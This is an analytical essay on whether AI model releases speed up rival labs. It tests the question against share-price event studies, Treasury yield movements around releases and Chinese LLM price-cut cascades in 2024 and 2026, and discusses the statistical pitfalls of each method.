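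Shares in the more exposed companies had already begun to outperform before the releases, which could mean that news leaked. But some of the rise before one release may also be a response to the previous one. The study follows each release from five trading days before to ten days after, or 16 days in total, so 29 releases would need 464 trading days to avoid any overlap. The sample has only about 540, and the releases were clustered.

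Exposure in this sense is also quite different from rivalry, and share-price results of this kind reveal very little about the other labs. The S&P 500 company with the highest exposure was AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, and the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. Similarly, Chou, Chen and He found in *OpenAI's technological announcements* that Taiwanese shares associated with AI did better than matched companies after OpenAI's announcements.

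### The problem of sign

Even if a study isolated the effect of a release on a rival lab's value, there would still be two obstacles to inferring whether the rival sped up.

The first is that a release affects a rival's value in two opposite ways. It may take customers from the rival, but it may also show that the market is larger or the technology more promising than investors had thought. Johannesson and colleagues give an example of each from other industries. When Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips in 2020, shares in its competitor AMD rose. When American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose because its drug's chances of approval looked better.

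Economists call the shared part of the effect contagion and the rest the competitive effect. A study can observe only their sum. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics* reports that when companies went bankrupt in the 1970s and 1980s, their competitors' share prices fell about 1 percent on average, but rose about 2.2 percent in industries with few competitors and little debt. If a strong model raises a rival's value by 4 percent through contagion and lowers it by 4 percent through competition, the study finds no effect, even though the rival has a strong reason to respond. This could have happened to Google after ChatGPT's release.

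The second obstacle is that a lab's value depends on how much profit it expects to make, while its reason to invest in a better model depends on how much *more* profit it would make with that model than without it. In this invented example, developing a better model costs 15.

| Situation | Profit with a better model | Profit without it | Gain from having it | Does the lab invest? | Value of the lab |
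|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 100 | 80 | 20 | Yes | 85 |
| After it, if customers switch easily | 70 | 20 | 50 | Yes, and it would pay to hurry | 55 |
| After it, if catching up wins few customers | 65 | 55 | 10 | No | 55 |

In both cases the lab's value falls by 35 percent, from 85 to 55, about as much as Zhipu's fell over Taboga's window. The release more than doubles what the lab gains from a better model in one case and makes the lab give up in the other. Even if investors priced the shares perfectly, the abnormal return would be the same in both cases.

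In an influential 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, tougher competition makes firms that are level with each other innovate more, because they can escape it by getting ahead, but makes firms that are well behind innovate less, because catching up earns them less. Leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first effect seems more likely to dominate among them. The net effect on a smaller lab such as MiniMax is harder to guess.

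A lower share price also makes it more expensive for a company to fund investment by selling shares. In July 2026 Zhipu raised about HK$31 billion by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each. At the 20 July closing price of about HK$890, it would have had to sell 78 percent more shares to raise the same amount. But Zhipu had completed the sale on 13 July, days before K3 came out, and expected the money to last until the end of 2027, so the fall may have had little immediate effect on what it could spend.

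Chip companies' sales depend on how much labs invest, so their shares should rise if investors expect a release to make rivals spend more. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 5.4 percent on 20 July, and *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) attributes this to expectations that competition between AI developers would increase spending on infrastructure. This is the closest the share-price evidence comes to showing that investors expected rivals to respond by investing. But SMIC could also have gained because K3 made Chinese AI look stronger in general, and chip shares elsewhere had just fallen.

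Investors can also be wrong about spending. The fall in Nvidia's share price after R1 implied that investors expected labs to buy fewer chips, or at least pay less for them. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga suggests that cheaper AI led people to use so much more of it that total demand for chips grew. Demand might have grown just as fast without R1, though, so the revenue figures cannot show that R1 made any lab move faster.

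Labs' later actions are similarly hard to attribute to either release. Taboga lists as responses to R1 the open models that OpenAI and Google released after it, but Google's Gemma series had begun in 2024. RTHK (2026) reported on the day of K3's release that mainland Chinese labs were speeding up their release cycles. It dated this shift to GLM-5.2 in June, so K3 cannot have started it. Google and Anthropic launched new models within eight days of K3, but they had begun work on them well before July.

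### Labs without a share price

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose reactions would matter most, had no publicly traded shares at either release, so investors had to use substitutes. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes a portfolio strategist who followed OpenAI's announcements for what they implied about other companies, "even though we can't play OpenAI directly".

The assets used as substitutes for OpenAI's shares fell by very different amounts after Kimi K3. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that traders often treat as a proxy for OpenAI, fell 9.0 percent on 17 July. Futures that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and track OpenAI's expected share price fell 5.0 percent over Taboga's window. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 0.5 percent. SoftBank and Microsoft own many other things, and Taboga cautions that the futures market may have too few traders to be informative.

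Dollar estimates are no better. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* quotes an analyst at the trading firm IG who said K3 had wiped $314 billion from valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Before K3 came out, investors had last valued the two companies at about $852 billion and $965 billion. The futures fell 5.0 percent for OpenAI and 1.8 percent for Anthropic, or about $60 billion in total at those valuations. Falls of that size would add up to $314 billion only if the companies were together worth more than $6 trillion, so the analyst must have used different prices or a different period.

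Share prices are also harder to interpret when companies own parts of their competitors. Alphabet competes with Anthropic and owns a stake in it, and Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI while developing its own models. Suppose Anthropic releases a model that adds $50 billion to its value and takes $5 billion from the value of Google's AI business. If Alphabet owned 10 percent of Anthropic, its gain and loss would cancel out. Even without the stake, a $5 billion loss would be 0.125 percent of the value of a $4 trillion company, far too little to detect.

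### Contaminated indices and leaked news

An event study assumes that the release did not affect the market index. But the largest companies in American indices are heavily involved in AI. If Nvidia made up 6 percent of the S&P 500 in January 2025, its fall accounted for about 1.0 percentage point of the index's 1.5-point drop, and the other companies fell by an average of only 0.5 percent. With that figure as the market's return, Alphabet's abnormal return is −3.6 percent instead of −2.55 percent, because the original calculation treated part of R1's effect as a general market decline.

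Johannesson and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with affected companies removed from the index, or using prices from the minutes around the news. It is hard to know in advance which companies to remove. When Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell, and few analysts would have thought to remove publishers from the index beforehand. Using prices from the minutes around the news works well when a release surprises everyone at a known time, but it would have missed almost all of the reaction to R1.

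Leaks and well-founded guesses also shrink the measured effect. If investors already give a release a probability p, the share price has adjusted for that much of it, and the release itself moves the price by only

(1 − p) × the full effect.

If investors already considered a strong model 80 percent likely, share prices would show only a fifth of its true effect on the day of release. Labs test models with customers and reporters learn launch dates, so this probably affects most releases by the large American companies. It may be one reason the two most dramatic cases came from Chinese labs whose progress few investors were following. A leak might also explain Zhipu's 9 percent fall the day before K3, but the new shares on the market could equally have caused it.

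### What Anthropic's listing makes possible

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Researchers can now measure how its share price changes when OpenAI or Google releases a model, instead of inferring the effect from SoftBank's or Amazon's.

Estimating Anthropic's beta will have to wait, because it usually takes 100 trading days or more of data and the shares had traded on only 11 by 4 December. The shares fell 6 percent before trading opened on their second day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). On 25 November they were down 9.6 percent in early trading, as 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic跌幅扩大至9.6%，最新总市值约9800亿美元，刷新上市以来新低* (2026) reported, while the Nasdaq Composite index was down 4.3 percent. Anthropic's abnormal return at that point was −5.3 percent if its beta was 1 and almost zero if its beta was 2.2, and analysts could not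 yet tell which beta was closer to the truth.

Such large movements also make it hard to detect the effect of any single release. If Anthropic's abnormal return varies by 5 percentage points a day, a study would need about 24 rival releases to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 2 percent at the usual significance threshold. OpenAI, Google and xAI released six comparable models between January and mid-June 2026, so collecting 24 at that rate would take nearly two years. Detection is harder still because traders widely see Anthropic as a stand-in for AI investment in general, as Reuters notes, so its shares also move with sentiment about the whole industry.

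The listing could be more useful for ranking Anthropic's own releases. If Anthropic's shares jump when it launches one model and barely move when it launches another, the first was probably a bigger advance than investors had expected. Researchers could then check whether rivals bring launches forward, cut prices or increase spending more often after the releases that raised Anthropic's value most. The share price would measure only how much each release surprised investors, and the rivals' actions would provide the evidence of a response.

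## Bond yields around thirty releases: what investors expect of AI progress

A share price mainly reflects the prospects of one company, but the yield on a long-term government bond depends on how investors expect the whole economy to do over the coming decades. If a release changes their view of how fast AI is advancing, yields may move. Andrews and Farboodi compiled their list of releases to test this. They found that yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) fall around releases, although the simplest theory predicts that good news about AI should raise them.

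### Why AI should affect interest rates

A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it pays out. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $67.56 if its yield is 4 percent and $68.21 if its yield is 3.9 percent. Yields therefore fall when people want to save more.

Expected growth raises bond yields. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer a higher return. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expected extinction has the same effect, because nobody would be around to spend the savings. Uncertainty lowers yields, since people who might turn out poor save as a precaution. The prospect of a disaster that people survive can also lower yields, because a bond that still pays out is especially valuable to someone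 who has lost other income.

Andrews and Farboodi combine growth, extinction and uncertainty in one formula. Leaving out influences unrelated to AI, the annual yield r on safe lending is roughly

r = ρ + γμ + δ − ½γ²nσ².

Here ρ is people's impatience, μ is expected growth in consumption, and δ is the annual chance that savings stop mattering, either through extinction or because the world becomes so rich that nobody needs them. The variance σ² measures uncertainty about growth, and n is the length of the loan in years, counted from when AI starts to affect growth. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ at 2, one more percentage point of expected growth raises the yield by two points, and one more point of annual extinction risk raises it by one.

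Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Halperin explained in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that extinction risk lowers share prices, while faster growth may or may not raise them. Growth brings larger profits but also higher interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. A bond's payments are fixed, so a change in its price mostly reflects how investors value future money. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the same releases.

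### Thirty overlapping windows

Andrews and Farboodi measured yields over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of the 30 release dates. Windows this long allow for leaks and slow reactions. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release.

Long windows overlap, though. In 2025 the average trading day fell inside almost four of the 30-day windows. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Grok 4.1 had been out for one trading day and GPT-5.1 for four, and GPT-5.2 was 16 trading days from release. A simple average would count that day's change in yields in full for all four models.

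Andrews and Farboodi instead use a regression, following an approach from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. It assumes that every release has the same typical effect on each day of its window, and that the effects of different releases add up. Writing α₀ for the effect on release day, α₁ for the effect one day later and so on, the change in yields on 18 November 2025 is

α₀ + α₁ + α₄ + α₋₁₆ + other news.

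The regression finds the values of α that best fit all the trading days together, and their sum is the cumulative change around a typical release. If releases differ in their effects, the estimates mix those effects in ways that are hard to separate. Andrews and Farboodi accept this because ignoring the overlap would be worse.

In the simple averages, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. In the regression, the decline begins 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi used placebo dates to test whether the decline could be due to chance. The p-value for 10-year Treasuries was below 0.005 with 15-day windows and 0.04 with 30-day windows.

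Those p-values are too low, because the study tests seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS (inflation-protected Treasuries). With twelve tests, one is fairly likely to look significant by luck. The correction compares the most extreme of the twelve results with the most extreme of the twelve in each placebo draw. This raises the p-value to 0.039 for the 15-day windows and 0.132 for the 30-day ones. Doubling the smaller one gives a single figure for both windows, 0.078.

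### Releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner

A release can disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the 30 dates using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. They used forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear, defined as a single system that passes a demanding Turing test, has general robotic skills and does well on tests of knowledge. In the 15 trading days on each side of a release, the median forecast moved earlier in 17 cases ("faster" releases) and later in 13 ("slower" releases).

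Yields fell significantly only around the faster releases, where the corrected p-values were 0.007 for the 15-day windows and 0.040 for the 30-day windows. For the slower releases, they were 0.976 and 0.744. Over the 15-day windows, yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between changes in forecasts and changes in 10-year TIPS yields. Over the 30-day windows, the correlation was 0.22 and not significant.

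This sorting is rough. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart in August 2025, so their 31-day windows share 29 days and nearly all the same news. Some slower releases may also have been good news in other respects. The forecast probability on a separate question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. That might explain why yields did not rise around the slower releases.

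The pattern holds up reasonably well in other checks. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank sent investors into safe bonds four days before GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, but removing that date, or any other single date, changes little. Removing certain sets of two or three dates makes the result for faster releases statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. The result also holds, at least for longer maturities, after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the nine faster releases of 2025, although nine are too few for a precise estimate.

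### The time-shift test

The placebo test assumes that labs don't hurry to answer their rivals. If they do, real releases will cluster more than placebo dates do. Three releases in one week have nearly the same window, so an unrelated fall in yields around that week would be counted three times. The placebo dates would make such coincidences look rarer than they are, and the p-values would be too small.

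Andrews and Farboodi therefore added a time-shift test, which slides the yield record past the fixed release dates by one to 199 trading days in either direction. Every comparison then has the same bunching, whatever caused it. They rerun the regression for each of the 398 shifts and count how many results are lower than the real one. If four are lower, the one-sided p-value is (1 + 4)/200, or 0.025, and the two-sided p-value is 0.05. They divide by 200 instead of 399 because neighbouring shifts give similar results and should not count as separate evidence.

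| Test and window on each side | All releases, 10-year Treasury | All releases, corrected | Faster releases, 10-year Treasury | Faster releases, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo dates, 15 days | below 0.005 | 0.039 | below 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Placebo dates, 30 days | 0.04 | 0.132 | 0.06 | 0.040 |
| Time shift, 15 days | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Time shift, 30 days | 0.19 | 0.150 | 0.13 | 0.120 |

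(A corrected p-value can be lower than the one for 10-year Treasuries because it draws on all twelve series.)

The evidence that yields fall is weaker under the time-shift test, but this doesn't mean that labs respond to each other. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight releases after 7 July 2025, leaving 22. Losing a quarter of the sample would raise the p-values even if every lab ignored its rivals. Running the placebo test on the same 22 dates would show how much of the difference comes from the smaller sample.

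The dropped releases include GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. These are the most likely examples of labs responding to each other, so the test that allows for such responses leaves out the period in which they would matter most. The test also assumes that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout, which is questionable for a period in which the Federal Reserve first raised interest rates and later cut them.

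For the faster releases and the shorter window, the corrected p-value of 0.030 is still fairly good evidence that yields fell, whether or not labs time their releases independently. The time-shift test keeps responses between labs from distorting the bond result, but it does not estimate how large those responses are.

### Open models and the opposite movement

Nearly all of these models are closed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Daniel Björkegren compared 24 closed models with 23 open ones, which anybody can download. By 15 trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to their trend. After an open release, they had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. The difference has a p-value below 0.01, but the rise after open releases is less certain, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the average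 effect was close to zero.

Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from Chinese labs, but neither fact seems to explain the difference. Yield changes did not vary with a model's score or its distance from the best model of the time, and among open models they did not vary with whether the lab was Chinese. They also did not differ meaningfully by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

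Björkegren's result makes it hard to use yields to measure how fast AI is advancing. Open and closed models use similar technology, and a strong release of either kind is news of progress. An open release also helps rivals most directly, because they can study and adapt the model. If yields fell whenever investors expected the field to speed up, they should fall after open releases too. Investors may instead care about who will profit from AI, or about how much companies will borrow to run open models on their own computers. Open and closed releases may also have happened to coincide with different economic news.

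### Why yields might fall on good news

In Andrews and Farboodi's formula, lower yields mean lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless wealth), or more uncertainty. More uncertainty would lower yields more for longer-term bonds, but they found almost no such pattern. The remaining explanations are that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

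Over the 30 releases, the fall in that annual chance adds up to 2.93 percentage points, so investors must have started with a chance at least that high. An annual chance of 2.93 percent implies a 59 percent chance of the event happening within 30 years. Few investors can have believed that in 2022, and Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

One other explanation, which holds even if investors expect more growth, is that the gains will be uneven. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca in which interest rates fall to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent. AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, while those whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more. Chen (2026) adds in *Hedging the Singularity* that households cannot fully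 insure themselves by buying shares, because much of the AI industry is privately owned. Alternatively, the gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, which would also increase demand for bonds.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that growth makes American government debt safer because tax revenue rises much faster than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. By that estimate, only 0.013 points of extra productivity growth would explain the 0.09-point fall they report in 10-year yields around 17 earlier releases. But if releases made the debt safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price, although they looked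 only at five-year contracts.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that people may also save more if they expect AI to create goods they can't buy today. A treatment that slowed ageing, for instance, would be worth saving for even for people who expected to be richer.

Spending on AI pushes yields up. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that economists at AMRO, a body that monitors Asian economies, studied 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. On the days when these companies announced the bonds, 10-year Treasury yields rose by about 0.038 percentage points more than on other days. If investors expected a release to make rivals borrow much more, yields should rise. They fell around closed releases, so either investors expected no such borrowing or something else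 outweighed its effect.

Analysts also disagreed about the direction of AI's effect in 2026. The 10-year yield reached 5.34 percent around the start of October, its highest since 2002, and strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). A strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) also thought investors might be expecting a productivity boom. But *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blamed government deficits for the rise, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Three weeks before that fall, the 10-year yield had dropped 0.09 points in one day, which *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni,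 2026) attributed to worries about AI and growth.

### News of progress and a cause of progress

Even if all these disputes were settled, and a fall in yields reliably meant that investors expected advanced AI sooner, the fall would not show that the release had sped anything up. Investors can learn from a release that progress is fast even if the release doesn't make it any faster.

Suppose investors expect AI to match the best human researchers in January 2036. A lab then releases a strong model, investors change their estimate to July 2035, and yields fall by 0.1 percentage points. This could happen whether rivals ignore the release or speed up because of it.

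| | Rivals ignore the release | Rivals speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Date investors expected before the release | January 2036 | January 2036 |
| Date they expect afterwards | July 2035 | July 2035 |
| Change in yields | −0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Date if the lab had not released the model | July 2035 | January 2036 |
| Effect of the release on the date | None | Six months earlier |

Yields could fall by the same amount whether rivals ignored the release, sped up or slowed down, because in each case investors could move their estimate of when rivals will succeed from January 2036 to July 2035. If rivals ignored the release, they were always going to succeed in July 2035, and investors had underestimated them. If rivals sped up, investors had been right about January 2036 until the release changed the rivals' plans. If rivals slowed down, the release could have delayed their success from January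 2035 to July 2035, which is still earlier than investors had expected.

The size of the movement suggests that most of it is due to news. Suppose AI will raise annual growth from 2 to 3 percent at some point in the next thirty years, and a release brings that point forward by a month. Average growth over the thirty years then rises by 1/360 of a percentage point. With γ at 2, the 30-year yield rises by about 0.006 points, whereas yields actually fell. For a change of 0.1 points, the release would have to bring that point forward by 18 months, far more than one release is likely to do. If AI raised growth by ten points instead of one, less than two months would be enough. But Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real interest rate in March 2026, 2.75 percent, was far below what it would be if investors expected such growth.

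Launch acceleration is an even smaller effect. If Google's release of Gemini 3 brought GPT-5.2 forward by as much as 20 days, that would hardly matter to the owner of a 30-year bond. Yields also can't be used to identify which lab responded. If a release made Google work faster and Meta give up, the yield would at best reflect the net effect on the economy.

Forecasters could address the causal question more directly. Before an expected release, they could estimate when rivals would reach a given level of capability if the lab launched this month and if it waited six months. The difference between the two estimates would be a forecast of capability acceleration. Forecasters would have to assume that the lab's reason for waiting was unrelated to its rivals, since a lab might wait because it knew they were far behind.

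## Chinese price cuts in 2024 and 2026

A lab can change its prices in an afternoon, while training a model takes months. In May 2024, seven Chinese companies cut prices for their language models or undercut their rivals within 16 days, the last four in two days. This was a price cascade, a series of cuts in which competing firms follow one another within hours, days or weeks.

Labs sell businesses access to their models by the token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) puts 1,000 tokens at about 750 English words, so a million tokens is about as long as several novels. Labs charge separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model writes (output).

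DeepSeek released its V2 model on 6 May 2024, charging 1 yuan ($0.14) per million tokens of input and 2 yuan for output. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for its Wenxin 4.0 model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Tencent and iFlytek also cut their prices, according to *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024).

| Date | Company | Price per million tokens | Time since previous |
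|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | Releases V2 at 1 yuan | – |
| 11 May | Zhipu | Cuts GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1 | 5 days |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Prices Doubao at 0.8 yuan | 4 days |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Cuts Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 | 6 days |
| 21 May | Baidu | Makes Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free | About 4 hours |
| 22 May | Tencent | Makes Hunyuan-Lite free and cuts Hunyuan-Pro by 70 percent | 1 day |
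| 22 May | iFlytek | Makes Spark Lite free | Same day |

Some companies did not join the price cuts. The start-up 01.AI kept its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan, and its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, said price wars hurt everyone in them. Moonshot tried asking users for tips instead.

### Were the companies reacting to each other?

A price cut takes little more than a decision, unlike a launch, which needs a finished model. Baidu could therefore have seen Alibaba's announcement, chosen a response and published it within four hours. People in the industry also described the cuts as reactions. Zhang Junlin, a research head at Sina Weibo, told Yicai that when one internet company cuts prices, the others have to follow because their models are so similar.

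But the four-hour gap is weak evidence on its own. If seven companies each announced a price at a random moment in a month of 160 working hours, there would be a 68 percent chance of at least two announcements falling within four hours of each other. The chance of four announcements in two consecutive days is lower, at about 5 percent. Even that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because journalists compiled the list after noticing a price war.

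The prices are stronger evidence than the launch dates that the companies were responding to one another. Zhipu matched DeepSeek's 1 yuan, ByteDance went slightly below it, Alibaba went below ByteDance, and Baidu charged nothing. If the five companies had chosen these prices independently, the chance that each would be no higher than the one before it would be 1 in 60. However, these are headline prices for selected models. Baidu gave away only its lighter models, and iFlytek still charged the equivalent of 21 yuan for its best one.

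Falling costs made the cuts possible. KrASIA reports that Chinese prices in 2023 had followed improvements in efficiency, and that Baidu had reduced the cost of running Wenxin to 1 percent of its original level. With savings that large, Baidu could cut its prices whenever it liked. The savings did not come from DeepSeek's release, though the release may have determined when Baidu passed them on to customers.

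Some companies may also have prepared their prices before DeepSeek's release. ByteDance was announcing Doubao's prices for business customers, which it would have had to do eventually even if DeepSeek had released nothing. No reporter has published an earlier plan for any of the cuts, so nobody can say how many days or weeks earlier they happened because of DeepSeek.

The strongest alternative explanation is a separate price war in cloud computing, in which Alibaba, Tencent and JD were already cutting fees. Fu Sheng, chief executive of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, said the big companies were using cheap models to win cloud customers, which start-ups could not do. This would explain why 01.AI and Moonshot didn't follow, but not why DeepSeek and Zhipu, two model developers, cut prices first. DeepSeek probably triggered the price cuts, while competition for cloud customers made the large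 companies willing to cut so deeply.

### The round of May and June 2026

The second cascade also began with DeepSeek, but it was slower. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). On 22 May it said that a temporary 75 percent discount on the larger model, V4-Pro, would become permanent (Caixin, *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms*, 2026). The discount had cut the highest price, which was for output, from 24 yuan to 6.

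Customers paid the same on 23 May as on 21 May. The discount was due to end on 31 May, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*, so the announcement cancelled a future price rise. Rivals could have been responding to the original discount, to the news that it would become permanent, or to neither.

Most of the cuts that followed come from Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*.

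| Company | Date in 2026 | Change | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Late May | Cuts MiMo-V2.5 by up to 99 percent | Lower running costs |
| Tencent | Week of 8 June | Cuts Hy-MT2-Pro by nearly 70 percent | Lower running costs |
| MiniMax | By mid-June | Halves the price of M3 | Promoting a new model |
| Alibaba | By mid-June | Offers 50 percent off Qwen3.7-Max | The "618" midyear shopping festival |
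| ByteDance | 15 June | Sells Seedance 2.0 Mini at half the price of the standard version | A smaller, new product |

Xiaomi's price cut is the most convincing reaction because it came within about a week of DeepSeek's announcement and applied to a model that developers could use instead of V4. ByteDance's is the least convincing because Seedance generates video, which makes it a poor substitute for V4-Pro, and because a smaller version of a model normally costs less. Alibaba holds sales for the shopping festival regardless of what DeepSeek does. Even so, Jiang (2026) writes in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek forced ByteDance and Tencent to follow.

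证券日报's *技术突破驱动成本下降 多款国产大模型宣布降价* (2026) ("Technical breakthroughs drive down costs") instead attributes the cuts by DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Tencent to technical advances. Digital Pakistan reports that when DeepSeek launched V4, it blamed the Pro version's price on a shortage of high-end computing power and predicted that it would fall sharply once Huawei's new chip systems arrived later in the year. But DeepSeek did not say whether more chips had made the permanent cut possible, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026).

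Not every company cut prices. Zhipu raised them because computing was expensive, according to TMTPost's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek* ("Zhipu raises prices, DeepSeek cuts them"). Soon after its own cuts, DeepSeek told customers on 29 June that it would charge double during peak hours, and in mid-August it announced much larger increases, according to Moon (2026), in *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. A fourfold increase would return V4-Pro's output price from 6 yuan to 24 yuan.

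### How much prices fall in an ordinary week

AI prices would be falling even if no company watched its rivals, so a cut counts as a reaction only if it is larger or earlier than the trend predicts. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. Over one week, that is a fall of

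1 − 13^(−1/52) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percent. Other estimates give somewhat different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at 5- to 10-fold. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price per token of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Price per token can fall faster than the cost of a benchmark score, because some newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question.

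| Estimate | Fall in a year | Fall in a week |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, low | 5-fold | 3.0% |
| *The Price of Progress*, high | 10-fold | 4.3% |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 4.8% |
| Demirer and colleagues, GPT-4 level | 32-fold | 6.4% |
| Roodman and Bye, just after a score is first reached | 75-fold | 8.0% |

All of these are tiny compared with the cuts. At Roodman and Bye's average rate, prices would take about 17 months to fall as far as Alibaba's cut from 20 yuan to 0.5, and six and a half months to match DeepSeek's 75 percent cut. In the four hours between Alibaba's announcement and Baidu's, prices would have fallen by about 0.1 percent at that rate.

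However, companies change their prices only occasionally. A company that keeps its price unchanged for 17 months while its costs fall will eventually make a large cut, with or without a rival. The size of the cut therefore mostly reflects how long the company waited, and evidence of a reaction has to come from several companies cutting their prices at the same time.

As a rough benchmark, Demirer and colleagues report that the price of an open model from a given supplier changes in 5.5 percent of weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. Suppose each of DeepSeek's six rivals in May 2024 had a 5.5 percent chance of changing its price in any given week. The chance of at least four doing so in one specified week, as Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek did, would be about 1 in 8,000.

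That calculation treats each company as if it sold one model. If each sold ten and their prices changed independently, the probability would be 23 percent. The true probability is somewhere between the two, because companies often reprice several models together and very few price changes are as large as Alibaba's. A better test would count only cuts above, say, 50 percent and use each company's own history to estimate how often it makes them.

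The trend is also an imperfect counterfactual because it already includes companies' reactions to their rivals. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall fastest just after a company reaches a new level of performance because it can charge a premium only until competitors catch up. If so, rivalry accounts for part of the 4.8 percent, and subtracting the whole figure would understate how much companies respond to one another.

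### Du's test for a break in May 2024

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, argues that competition permanently changed the trend in May 2024. Du collected 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026 and applied a Chow test, which checks whether two trend lines fit a series much better than one. If S is the sum of squared errors around a single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around separate lines before and after a chosen date, then

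F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/2] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 4)],

where n is the number of prices. With the 60 prices in the test, Du's best date was 1 May 2024, where F was 5.74 and the p-value 0.005. Splitting the series there removes about 17 percent of the squared errors.

The p-value is too low because Du calculated F for every possible date and kept the highest. When the search covers the middle 70 percent of a series, the usual correction raises the F needed for significance at the 5 percent level from about 3.2 to 5.86, and Du's F is slightly below that.

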